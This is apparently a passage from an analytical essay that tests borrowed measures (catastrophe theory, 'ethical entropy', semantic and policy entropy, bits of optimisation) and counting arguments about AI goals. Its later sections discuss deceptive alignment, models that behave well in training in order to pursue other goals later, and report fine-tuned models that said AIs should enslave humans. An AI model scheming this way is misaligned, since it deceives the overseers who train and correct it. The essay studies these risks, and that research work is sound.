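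The idea of a fixed capacity didn't fit people well. An engineer can calculate a telephone line's capacity from its bandwidth and noise, and that capacity doesn't improve with use. In 1959 J. A. Leonard had people press down with whichever finger felt a vibration, and they took hardly longer with eight choices than with two. In the same year G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades reported on a person who, after tens of thousands of trials, was about as fast with four choices as with two. So the time per bit depends on practice and on how naturally the response fits the signal, neither of which appears in Shannon's theory.

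Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven" contains a success and an instructive failure. The success concerned judgements of a single quality, such as pitch. Irwin Pollack played people one tone at a time from a set they had learned and asked them to name it by number. As he added tones to the set, the mutual information between tone and answer levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which corresponds to naming six tones without error. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch barely raised this limit, though it should have raised it a lot if the limit came from the ear's ability to tell neighbouring tones apart.

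Miller then asked whether short-term memory also holds a fixed number of bits. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits, each of which carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, for a total of about 23 bits. An English word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so a memory with room for 23 bits should hold two words, or at most three. People actually remember about five, or 50 bits. The limit applies to the number of familiar units, which Miller called chunks, almost regardless of how much information each contains. Information theory was useful here because it gave a numerical prediction that could be tested, and the test showed that counting items described the limit better than counting bits.

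By the 1970s information theory had largely dropped out of psychological theory, and little of it remained except the word "bit". One reason is that Shannon's messages are labels without structure, whereas the things people perceive have an order and resemble one another. Suppose a listener hears one of four equally likely tones, names it correctly half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. The mutual information is 1 bit whether the listener mixes up neighbouring tones (1 with 2, and 3 with 4) or more distant ones (1 with 3, and 2 with 4). The measure therefore does not distinguish the two patterns, although a psychologist would want to know why a person confuses distant tones but not neighbouring ones.

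### The cusp model and Thom's theorem

Catastrophe theory, which the French mathematician René Thom developed, is about sudden jumps that follow from gradual changes. Its most used model is the cusp, which Zeeman, in *Catastrophe Theory*, presented to general readers in 1976. It has one behaviour x and two controls, a and b, and it starts from a function

V(x) = ¼x⁴ − ½bx² − ax

One can picture V as the height of a landscape and the system as a marble that rolls downhill and comes to rest in a valley. At the bottom of a valley, or the top of a hill, the slope is zero:

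x³ − bx − a = 0

If b is zero or negative, there is one valley for every value of a, and the marble moves smoothly as a changes. If b is 3 and a is 0, there are valleys at x = −1.73 and x = 1.73, with a hill between them. If the marble starts in the left valley and a rises while b stays at 3, the landscape tilts and the left valley grows shallower until it disappears at a = 2. The marble, which has moved gradually to x = −1, then rolls to x = 2. Lowering a to just under 2 doesn't bring it back. It stays on the right until a = −2, where the right valley disappears and the marble rolls from x = 1 to x = −2. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. For any positive b, the jumps happen on the curve 27a² = 4b³, which has the pointed shape that gives the cusp its name.

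Zeeman built a toy that works this way from a cardboard disc and two rubber bands. As the free end of one band is moved steadily, the disc turns a little and then swings round. V is the energy stored in the bands. Zeeman used the same surface to model a dog that is both angry and afraid, measuring rage by how open its mouth is and fear by how flat its ears are. The model implies that a furious dog, made steadily more afraid, will keep attacking for a while and then suddenly flee. Nobody knows what in a dog corresponds to the rubber bands. Zeeman suggested stable states in the brain, but acknowledged that the model so far described behaviour without explaining it.

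Catastrophe theory was authoritative because of Thom's theorem, which applies to a system that minimises or maximises a smooth function and has at most four controls. The function must also be generic, meaning that a slight change to it does not alter the kind of jump. Under these conditions, the equilibrium surface has one of seven standard shapes near any point where the equilibrium breaks down. With two controls, the only possible shapes are the fold, which is a single edge, and the cusp. Two surfaces count as having the same shape if smoothly stretching and bending the axes turns one into the other, so the theorem doesn't specify what the controls are, where the cusp lies or how large a jump is.

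Zeeman went further and wrote that whenever a continuously changing force has an abruptly changing effect, a catastrophe must describe the process. This claim omits the conditions the process has to meet. With a single behaviour variable, the function V always exists, because one can add up any smooth force along a line. With two or more, V exists only if the cross-effects match, the condition that the marginal utilities of bread and cheese did not meet. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, calls this requirement a serious problem for many economic models. Rosser also notes that time cannot serve as a control, though many applications used it as one. Some systems move from rest into a repeating cycle, which has no valley to settle in. Zeeman's own article mentions brain waves as a case that the seven shapes do not cover.

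### Prison disturbances

Zeeman and several colleagues applied the cusp to unrest in prisons, in work that includes *Prison disturbances* (1976). The controls were "tension" and "alienation", and the data came from Gartree Prison in England in 1972. As Rosser describes it, Zeeman measured alienation as the sum of punishments and segregation, and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to see the governor and welfare visits. Zeeman then saw two cusps in the scatter of points.

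Both measures could be wrong. An outbreak of flu would raise "tension", and because prisons punish and segregate people for taking part in disorder, "alienation" partly measures the thing it is supposed to predict. Researchers can also choose which records to use. If a prison keeps ten kinds, and a researcher picks two for one control and three of the rest for the other, there are 2,520 possible models, and some of them will probably look like a cusp by chance. Trade economists had much less freedom to choose their measures, since the distance from Paris to Tokyo is fixed.

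A fair test would also compare the cusp with a simpler model. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 21 shows both jumps and hysteresis, so these alone do not require a cusp. The cusp also predicts that the gap between the two thresholds should shrink as b falls and reach zero at the cusp point. In the equation above, the gap is 4 when b is 3 and 0.5 when b is 0.75, so near the cusp point, dividing b by four divides the gap by eight. With independent measures of tension and alienation, one could fit the model to half of a prison's records and check whether the gap shrinks at that rate in the other half.

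### The attack and the defence

In 1977 the mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked such applications of catastrophe theory in *Nature*. Rosser sorts the critics' main complaints into too much reliance on qualitative description, spurious numbers, and mathematical assumptions that the applications did not meet. A follow-up, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), took a model of war by Carlos Isnard and Zeeman as its main case and argued that the catastrophes in such models only restate the fact that sudden changes happen. This seems right about the war model as Zeeman's article presents it. In the model, a nation facing a high threat and a high cost jumps between attack and surrender, but the article gives no unit for threat and no date or level at which the jump should come.

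Supporters quickly answered with several letters, including the physicist Michael Berry's to *Nature*, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). *On deducing the presence of catastrophes* (Poston, 1978) credits the letters with exposing "many errors, misquotations etc." in the attack. Supporters had a good case in physics, where the function V is known. The bright curve that sunlight makes in a coffee cup is a cusp, and so is the snap of a loaded beam. Zahler and Sussmann accepted that such uses could work. Thom came to accept much of the criticism of the other uses, and wrote in 1983 that the main complaint about the models' practical inadequacy was "in essence well founded".

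Rosser accepts most of the criticism of the prison model but thinks that economists rejected too much. Sussmann and Zahler had argued that a local fit never confirms the whole shape, because some surface can fit any set of points. Rosser replies that this objection would count against every nonlinear statistical model. Methods for estimating a cusp exist, and in 1986 the economists Fischer and Jammernegg applied one to American data from 1957 to 1983. They placed the cusp at about 7 percent unemployment and 7 percent expected inflation, with the economy jumping to a high-inflation state in 1973–74. This claim is measurable, but they estimated the cusp after the jumps had happened.

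The stock market is Rosser's best example. Zeeman had explained crashes by the balance between investors who buy when a share is cheap and speculators who buy because it is rising. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because its speculators lacked rational expectations, meaning they made systematic errors in forecasting prices. That objection looked weak after American shares fell 22 percent in one day in October 1987, and models with both kinds of trader are now common. Rosser is surely right about the objection, but few of the newer models use catastrophe theory. Mainly Zeeman's idea about traders survived, and that idea does not need a cusp.

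Zeeman's treatment of the market also shows how a modeller can avoid a test. The cusp is symmetrical, so it allows sudden leaps upwards as well as crashes. Markets usually recover slowly, and Zeeman explained this by adding a feedback in which speculators leave after a crash, moving the market back to the smooth part of the surface. The explanation is plausible, but Zeeman added it to fit a known pattern. A better test is the claim in the same passage that crashes are worse when speculators hold more of the market, because researchers can measure that share before a crash.

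Later reviewers disagree about how much of catastrophe theory is worth saving. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blames many of the bad reactions to it on simplistic applications that were not designed for statistical testing. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure and concludes that the theory has limited relevance for them.

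### Trying an exponential on AI agents

Liu's exponential for the growing disorder of a team of AI agents also lacks a derivation, but it would not be hard to test. The experimenter first needs a measure of disorder that doesn't use the formula, such as the share of facts on which the agents' records disagree. Suppose this share is 5 percent at the start and 10 percent after five rounds. An exponential through those two points doubles every five rounds and reaches 80 percent at round 20, while a straight line reaches 25 percent.

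Before running the remaining rounds, the experimenter should write down both numbers and the result that would count against each. (Researchers have fixed predictions in advance this way for language models that judge other models' answers.) Five rounds could not distinguish the curves, because both were constructed to pass through those points. A measured value near 80 percent at round 20 would favour the exponential, but only up to about that round, because the exponential passes 100 percent before round 22.

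## Check that the quantity measures what its name says: entropy as a score

Measuring the disorder of AI agents helps only if the measurement captures disorder. A borrowed quantity can have an exact definition and give steady readings, yet not measure what its name suggests. A reader can check this by inventing a few cases where the right verdict is obvious, working out by hand the score the definition gives each one, and seeing whether the scores rank the cases sensibly. Fadli's "ethical entropy" is a good case to practise on because Fadli went on to measure it in real models.

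### How Fadli measures ethical entropy

Fadli's measurement paper sorts each answer from a language model into one of five classes: helpful and aligned, helpful but misaligned, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and off-topic. A small language model trained on 1,500 human-labelled answers does the sorting. The ethical entropy of a model on a given prompt is the Shannon entropy of the shares of its answers that fall in each class. With five classes, it can be at most ln 5, or about 1.61 nats.

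Fadli used 100 prompts, half from a set of questions that test truthfulness and half from a set of harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. In each of four model families (Llama 3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini), Fadli compared a version tuned to follow instructions with a less aligned one. The untuned versions of Claude and Gemini are not public, so Fadli used earlier or less safety-tuned models for those families. Entropy averaged 0.70 nats for the less aligned models and 0.12 for the tuned ones, a reduction of 83 percent.

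### Five invented models

Here is what the definition gives for five imaginary models answering one prompt:

| Answers | Ethical entropy (nats) | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct help | 0 | 100% |
| Always misaligned help | 0 | 0% |
| Half correct help, half justified refusal | 0.69 | 100% |
| 97.5% correct help, 2.5% misaligned help | 0.12 | 97.5% |
| 2.5% correct help, 97.5% misaligned help | 0.12 | 2.5% |

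A model that is always misaligned gets a perfect score, and a model that never gives an unacceptable answer scores almost the same as the average of Fadli's less aligned models. The tuned models' score of 0.12 could mean that nearly all their answers are good or that nearly all are bad. In the original paper, Fadli writes that zero entropy represents perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". The formula doesn't include that condition, yet the abstract describes the quantity as a measure of divergence from intended goals.

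The third row needs a borderline prompt, perhaps a question about picking locks, which a model could reasonably either answer or decline. But if someone pooled the answers to all 100 prompts before computing the entropy, a flawless model would score about 0.69 on Fadli's own prompts, because roughly half call for help and half for refusal.

One can fix this by reporting the share of acceptable answers, or minus the logarithm of that share, which is the KL divergence from a target model that always answers acceptably. The logarithmic score is 0.03 nats for the model that gives correct help 97.5 percent of the time and 3.69 nats for the one that does so 2.5 percent of the time. Fadli reports a KL divergence of 0.42 nats between the tuned and the less aligned models, but this measures how much tuning changed the behaviour and would be just as large if the models had been tuned to do harm.

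### Changing the classes changes the score

Merging two classes never raises the entropy and can lower it a lot. A model that gives correct and misaligned help equally often scores 0.69 nats when the two have separate classes and 0 when both count as "helpful". Fadli found that using three classes instead of five lowered the scores by 0.15 to 0.22 nats, and presents this as a reason to prefer five.

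That may be a good reason, but Fadli also suggests that regulators could set a limit of 0.2 nats, and the choice of classes changes the score by about that much. A model that fails at 0.35 nats with five classes could pass with three. The measurements also can't be compared with the 1.69 nats from Fadli's original simulation, which is above the highest entropy possible with five classes.

The paper also proposes an automatic alarm for models in use. The alarm samples 50 answers per prompt and goes off when the entropy changes by more than 0.001 nats from one prompt to the next. The entropy is 0 when all 50 answers fall in the same class and 0.098 when one falls in a different class, so the alarm would go off almost constantly. But it would not go off if a model switched from always helping correctly to always giving misaligned help, because the entropy would be 0 before and after.

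### Alignment work that always balances

Fadli's law has two terms to measure, entropy production σ and alignment work γ. To estimate σ, the measurement paper takes the drift of a less aligned model over a series of interactions and assumes that no alignment work is going on. It then obtains the alignment work in the tuned model by rearranging the law:

γ = σ − dS/dt

where dS/dt is the tuned model's own drift. For GPT-4 this gives 0.013 − 0.001 = 0.012 nats per step. Any other pair of drift rates would have satisfied the equation equally well. If the tuned GPT-4 had drifted at 0.020, its alignment work would have been −0.007, and the law would still have held. Fadli finds the results "remarkably consistent across models", at 0.012 to 0.013, but the tuned models hardly drifted, so the last column of the results mostly repeats the first. A real test would measure alignment work separately,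 say by the number of corrections a model receives, and then predict the drift.

The reported drift rates are hard to believe. At 0.013 nats per step, entropy would rise by 13 nats over the protocol's 1,000 steps, but its maximum is 1.61 nats. A model starting from zero would reach that maximum after 124 steps. In one of Fadli's case studies, a conversational model goes from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions, or 0.0007 nats per step, about an eighteenth of the reported rate.

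The theory is also about drift during training, whereas Fadli measured models that were only answering prompts. The theory's formula for the noise contribution to σ contains the square of the learning rate, the size of the steps in training. The learning rate is zero when a model is only answering prompts, so this part of the drift is also zero and something else must have moved the scores.

The original paper derived a threshold that measurements could contradict. The least alignment work that keeps a model stable is (λ/2) ln N, where N is the number of parameters and λ measures how sensitive the model is to changes in them. With Fadli's λ of 1.2, a model the size of Llama 3 70B needs about 15 nats. The measurement paper infers 0.013 nats per step for that model, which stayed stable. We can't tell whether this refutes the threshold until the difference in units is resolved.

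### What survives

Fadli's study still found that, given the same prompts, tuned models in all four families spread their answers over fewer classes than the less aligned ones. The entropies computed from the classifier's labels correlate at 0.91 with those from human labels, and the classifier confuses aligned with misaligned help in fewer than 3 percent of cases. The favoured class was probably the right one most of the time, which readers could check if the paper reported what share of each model's answers fell in each of the five classes. "Behavioural variability" would be an accurate name for the score.

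Liu claims less for "intelligence entropy", the exponential for teams of AI agents. Liu warns that equating it with thermodynamic entropy would create false expectations of precise measurement, and describes disorder as a composite that other indicators can only approximate. Liu also limits the analogy, saying that the growth of entropy in physics is irreversible, whereas engineers can suppress disorder among agents from outside. This distinction is slightly wrong, since physical entropy can also be suppressed from outside, as in a refrigerator. Liu also later labels one layer of the engineering framework "Physical Laws". Still, the warning makes readers less likely to mistake a disorder score for a physical measurement.

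### Semantic entropy and made-up answers

Entropy is a good score when the goal is to measure how spread out something is. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, is an example. Computing it involves asking a model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning (two answers go together if each implies the other), and taking the entropy over the groups.

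The grouping matters because the same thought can be worded in many ways. Ten differently worded answers that all give Paris as the capital of France have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if one counts wordings, and 0 if one counts meanings. If the ten answers named five cities, twice each, the semantic entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61 nats. A model's answers should vary less in meaning when it has learned the fact than when it has not.

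In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by comparing the score with whether the answers were correct. The test could have failed, because correctness played no part in computing the score. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy was higher for a randomly chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for an entropy that ignores meaning and 50 percent for chance.

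Semantic entropy has the same limitation as ethical entropy. A model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time scores 0. Farquhar and colleagues, however, claimed to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, and explicitly excluded consistent errors.

The limit matters more when researchers use the score in new ways. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) orders training questions from low to high semantic entropy so that training goes from easy to hard. A question that a model always gets wrong in the same way would count as easy. Training can also make consistent errors more common. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the more a model's entropy collapses in training, the worse its confidence matches its accuracy.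 A detector that relies on a model giving conflicting answers will probably work less well on such models.

Low semantic entropy can even be undesirable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by strategy and calculated an effective number of strategies, e to the power of the entropy. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a 90/10 split counts as 1.38. Every training method they could assess reduced this number, by between 0.1 and 16 percent. Models trained with methods that kept more strategies also tended to solve more problems at least once in 64 attempts, though this comparison covers only five or six methods at each model size.

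### Policy entropy and the skill of a model

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. A language model chooses the next token, a word or piece of a word, and policy entropy is usually the average entropy of this choice, so the name is accurate. It is less clear whether policy entropy also measures how much a model can still learn, as many researchers have supposed.

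Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems that a program could mark. Over 2,400 training steps, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. Accuracy R and entropy H followed a fitted curve:

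R = −a e^H + b

Since e^H is the effective number of tokens the model is choosing between, each extra option lowers accuracy by a points. With a = 10 and b = 60, a model that chooses between two tokens on average scores 40. Its maximum score is 50, reached when it has only one option.

Cui and colleagues tested the curve fairly by fitting a and b to the first 36 steps of training and predicting the next 200. The typical error was only 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. They cautioned that the law might not be universal, because other researchers using different models or training data had seen different patterns.

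But two quantities that both change quickly and then level off will often lie on a smooth curve, whether or not one drives the other. Interventions are more informative. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running the same team's methods in a reinforcement learning library, reports results from deliberately keeping entropy high. With one method, entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary training, and the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.8 to 52.2. The fitted curve predicts a lower score at higher entropy. It describes training without interference, as Cui and colleagues stated, and poorly predicts what happens when someone changes the entropy on purpose.

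Later work has further weakened the link between entropy and performance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded a model's answers by coin toss. Whether entropy rose or fell depended on clipping, a common rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Accuracy could improve either way, and they concluded that policy entropy has no deterministic causal relationship with performance. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods at two model sizes and found that the methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71 percent of a standard set of mathematics problems, up from 36 percent before training.

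### The formula that held up better

Cui and colleagues also derived how entropy changes in a single small update. A language model gives each token a score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities p. To a first approximation,

change in H ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where Δz is the change in a token's score and the covariance is an average over tokens weighted by their probabilities. Entropy therefore falls when training favours what the model already tends to do, and rises when it favours something rare.

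A model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. If an update raises the common token's score by 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.0198 nats, and it actually falls by 0.0194. If the update raises the rare token's score by the same amount instead, the predicted rise is 0.0198 nats and the actual rise is 0.0201.

Yu and colleagues checked the formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models. It predicted the direction of change in 42 of them, with a median error of 12.7 percent in the size of the change. They ran each method only once per model size, and all the models came from one family. Even so, the formula predicted these changes much better than entropy predicted accuracy.

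The derivation also shows where the formula should fail. Rewards assigned by coin toss are unrelated to the probabilities, so the covariance averages zero and the formula predicts no change in entropy. Chen and colleagues found changes, because the formula leaves out clipping and smaller second-order effects. For a model with two options and no clipping, they calculated that the second-order effects lower entropy on average if the more likely option has a probability below 0.824, and raise it if the probability is above that.

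### Why the total is ambiguous

An exact decomposition from Yu and colleagues explains why the amount of entropy reveals so little about skill. If a model's answer to a problem is right with probability p, then

H = h(p) + p H(right) + (1 − p) H(wrong)

Here h(p) is the entropy of being right or wrong, and the other two entropies measure the variety among right solutions and among wrong ones. Suppose a model produces four solutions equally often, two right and two wrong. The total entropy is 2 bits, with 1 bit from h(p), half a bit from the variety among right solutions, and half a bit from the variety among wrong ones. Training that removes any two solutions leaves 1 bit, but accuracy becomes 100 percent if it removes both wrong ones, 0 if it removes both right ones, and 50 percent if it removes one of each.

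Looking at the separate terms also helps reconcile the two opposite accounts of failure, one as rising entropy and the other as falling entropy. Truong and Truong worry that falling entropy trades long-term adaptability for short-term performance, which is plausible if training removes good alternatives. Fadli's tuned models may have lost mostly bad ones. Total entropy fell in both cases, and only the separate terms could show whether the lost alternatives were good or bad.

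### Bits of optimisation

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a score that does include a ranking of outcomes, which ethical entropy lacks. To measure how strongly some process has optimised the world, take all the outcomes that could have happened and find the share that are at least as good, by the process's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Then

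bits of optimisation = −log₂(share at least as good)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possible outcomes scores 10 bits, and one in the best half scores 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the fraction.

The score depends on which outcomes count as possible. Suppose a delivery driver finds the shortest of 1,024 routes through a town, which scores 10 bits. If 1,008 of those routes are so roundabout that nobody would consider them, it is just as reasonable to count only the other 16, and the same choice then scores 4 bits. Yudkowsky acknowledged this, listing a way of measuring the space of outcomes among the things needed before calculating a score. Two scores are comparable only if they are based on the same space of outcomes, measured in the same way.

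They must also share a ranking. Suppose a developer draws 1,024 answers from a language model and keeps the one rated highest by a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score answers. Among those answers, this choice is 10 bits of optimisation by the reward model's ranking. If the people whose judgements trained the reward model would place the same answer only in the top quarter, it is 2 bits by their ranking.

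## Ask what is being counted: arguments from the second law and from numbers of possible states

A score in bits of optimisation depends on which outcomes count as possible, and so does any argument that something will probably happen because it can happen in more ways. Such an argument needs a measure, which is a rule for weighting the possibilities, and a process that reaches them in proportion to those weights. Physicists can justify both for a gas, but arguments about AI usually lack at least one of them.

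### Why counting works for a gas

In the 1870s, Ludwig Boltzmann explained the second law by counting arrangements of molecules. If a box holds 100 molecules and we record only which half each one is in, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. Only one has every molecule on the left, while about 96 percent have between 40 and 60 there. With a mole of gas, the typical imbalance between the halves is about one part in a trillion, so a gas that starts in one half spreads out and stays spread out.

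The even weights come from mechanics. A microstate lists the position and momentum of every molecule. As an isolated gas evolves, any region of microstates moves to a region of the same volume, a result called Liouville's theorem. A weighting that gives equal volumes equal weight therefore stays the same over time, whereas most other weightings would change.

The gas also has to move among its microstates, which collisions normally ensure. In the early 1950s Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses joined by slightly nonlinear springs. They put all the energy into one slow wave and expected it to spread over waves of every length. Instead it passed among a few waves and then returned almost entirely to the first, even though many other states were available to the chain.

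### Counting goals

The alignment version of the argument is that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and only a few of them are good for people, so training will probably produce a bad one. Fadli's law of ethical entropy rests on the same argument, applied to the settings of a network. Researchers have most often debated the version about scheming, also called deceptive alignment. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to get through it and pursue some other goal later.

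*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) borrows an analogy in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever the text tells him, and Blaise Pascal because he fears punishment. Christ corresponds to a model with the intended goal built in, Luther to a model that refers to what its developers want, and Pascal to a schemer. Hubinger counts one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal.

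Hubinger also gives a more concrete version based on simplicity. Suppose a model consists of a picture of the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. All three kinds of model need much the same picture and procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of the goal's description. The intended goal may be complicated, while a schemer's goal can be as short as "as many paperclips as possible, forever". If each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, and the intended goal needs 10 bits more, the schemer outweighs the intended model by about 1,000 to 1. Hubinger doesn't know whether the real gap is closer to 10 bits or 10,000.

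The extra computation that scheming requires weighs against the count, because a schemer has to work out on each task that playing along serves its real goal. Hubinger therefore thinks a preference for fast algorithms would work against schemers, but he expects that preference to be weak, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to generalise badly.

### The overfitting parody

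*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a version of the counting argument that the researcher Joe Carlsmith set out. According to this version, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to score well in training, while schemers can score well with a very wide range of goals. There are therefore "more" schemers, and other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

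They reply with a parody that has the same structure, whose conclusion is that training should produce a network that memorises its training data, even though trained networks usually generalise. The reasoning is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, while one that has only memorised can do almost anything on other inputs, so there are "more" memorisers.

A yes/no function of 10 bits, such as whether more than half of them are 1, has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. If a network has learned the right answers for 512 inputs, 2⁵¹² functions (about 10¹⁵⁴) still fit, and only one of them is right on all the other inputs. If training was equally likely to pick any of them, the network would get about half of the unseen inputs right, and its chance of getting even 60 percent right would be below 1 in 300,000. Yet networks often do much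 better than that on simple rules.

Belrose and Pope use four-digit addition as an example, which has 100 million possible problems. Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of them. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions fail on the remaining problems, but the network generalised.

Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing poorly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on a fresh test. The same kind of network, trained in the ordinary way, reached 98.5 percent accuracy.

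So training doesn't choose evenly among the functions that fit the training data. If it did, networks couldn't generalise. They also couldn't generalise if every function were equally likely to be the true one, because the unseen answers would then be random and independent of the training data. Networks generalise because training favours certain functions, and many tasks people set happen to have solutions of that kind.

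### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger replies that the parody counts the wrong things. A sound argument counts the programs or network settings that produce each function, and simple functions have many more of these than complex ones.

Suppose a program has 1,100 bits of memory. The majority rule for 10-bit inputs might take 20 bits of memory, which leaves 1,080 bits that can hold anything, so 2¹⁰⁸⁰ programs implement it. A program that stores a table of all 1,024 answers has to get 512 entries right to fit the training data. The other 588 bits are free, which gives 2⁵⁸⁸ programs. Ignoring a few bits of overhead, the simple rule has 2⁴⁹² times as many programs as all the tables combined. On this count, one should expect generalisation.

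The parody may differ from the case of scheming in how much extra information the program needs. In the example, a program that applies the majority rule to the training inputs and does something else on the rest would have to store which inputs were which. For a random half of 1,024 inputs, that takes about 1,019 bits. A schemer also has to distinguish being in training from having a real chance to defect, but this might take little extra information for a model that has already learned a lot about how developers train and deploy AI. The failure of the overfitting argument therefore doesn't automatically carry over to scheming.

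But Hubinger's answer gives up much of the argument's original appeal. Alexander Turner, whose own counting theorems come up below, objected that "only one Christ" can't be a count of network settings. In a network with a layer of 100 hidden units, the units can be reordered in 100! ways, about 10¹⁵⁸, without changing what the network computes. Hubinger replied that the talk had explained the argument only at a high level. That is fair, but once simplicity determines how much each possibility counts, the long list of things a Pascal could want is no longer the evidence. One has to show that a schemer is simpler as a whole, including its extra reasoning, and nobody has done this for a real network.

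### Which measure to use

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the general problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends evenly around the circle, 1/2 if one picks a point evenly along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint evenly over the disc. Each method picks evenly over something different, so there is no right answer until someone specifies how the chord is drawn.

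For neural networks, the closest thing to Boltzmann's measure is probably volume in parameter space. Training starts from random parameter settings with a known distribution, so we can ask what share of those settings would fit the data by chance, and what share of those that fit have some further property. Chris Mingard and colleagues, whose work Hubinger cites, compared the share of fitting settings that produce a given function with how often training found that function, and the two were fairly similar. This is the right kind of evidence because it provides both a measure and a reason to think that training follows it. But nobody can calculate the volume of settings that would make a large language model a schemer.

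Simplicity is hard to define. Belrose and Pope point out that if "simple" means short in a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, calling schemers simple only restates the claim that they are likely. If it means whatever kind of solution networks tend to learn, we still have to find out what kind that is. (Under certain conditions, one can derive a Bayesian preference for simpler solutions.) Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have a separate slot for a goal. If a network learns many habits that suit particular situations, and people only later describe the result as a goal, training never selects a goal from a set of possible goals.

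The path of training matters as well. Carlsmith, who puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument than on the strict one, gives a toy example. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal. If each training update could halve the number of candidates, 100 updates would be enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, updates respond only to differences in performance, so even a million won't remove schemers that score exactly as well as other models. The original ratio may hardly matter if scheming lowers performance even slightly.

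Good behaviour in training fits more than one goal, so it can't show by itself which goal a model has. This part of the counting argument survives and is useful, though it is weaker than a forecast. The hazy argument is that since many goals could lead to scheming, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to dismiss it. Belrose and Pope reject this too, because one could have said the same about overfitting. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, which seems too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't give a reason to expect the opposite, and they only sketch their positive case, that networks favour shallow computations and functions that change little as their inputs change.

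In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader objects that almost any measure would give friendly goals a tiny share. The author replies that most DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would produce no legs, yet evolution had little difficulty producing them. The author accepts that counts provide some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the further the counts are from how developers actually train these systems. This looks about right, but biologists also know why legs are useful to animals. The missing equivalent for an AI's goals is an account of what training rewards and what models learn from it.

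### Which goals trained models acquire

Experiments can address that directly. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of to get the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. The agent learned the intended rule, even though an enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted the new data.

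Language models are harder to predict. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time. The original model gave none. The effect went away when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class.

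This is evidence against the view that models learn only what developers reward, but it doesn't support treating all possible goals as equally likely either. Writing insecure code is compatible with countless goals, and picking one of them at random would have produced an arbitrary goal. The model instead behaved like a familiar kind of villain, presumably because its earlier training had made "malicious" an easy trait to adopt.

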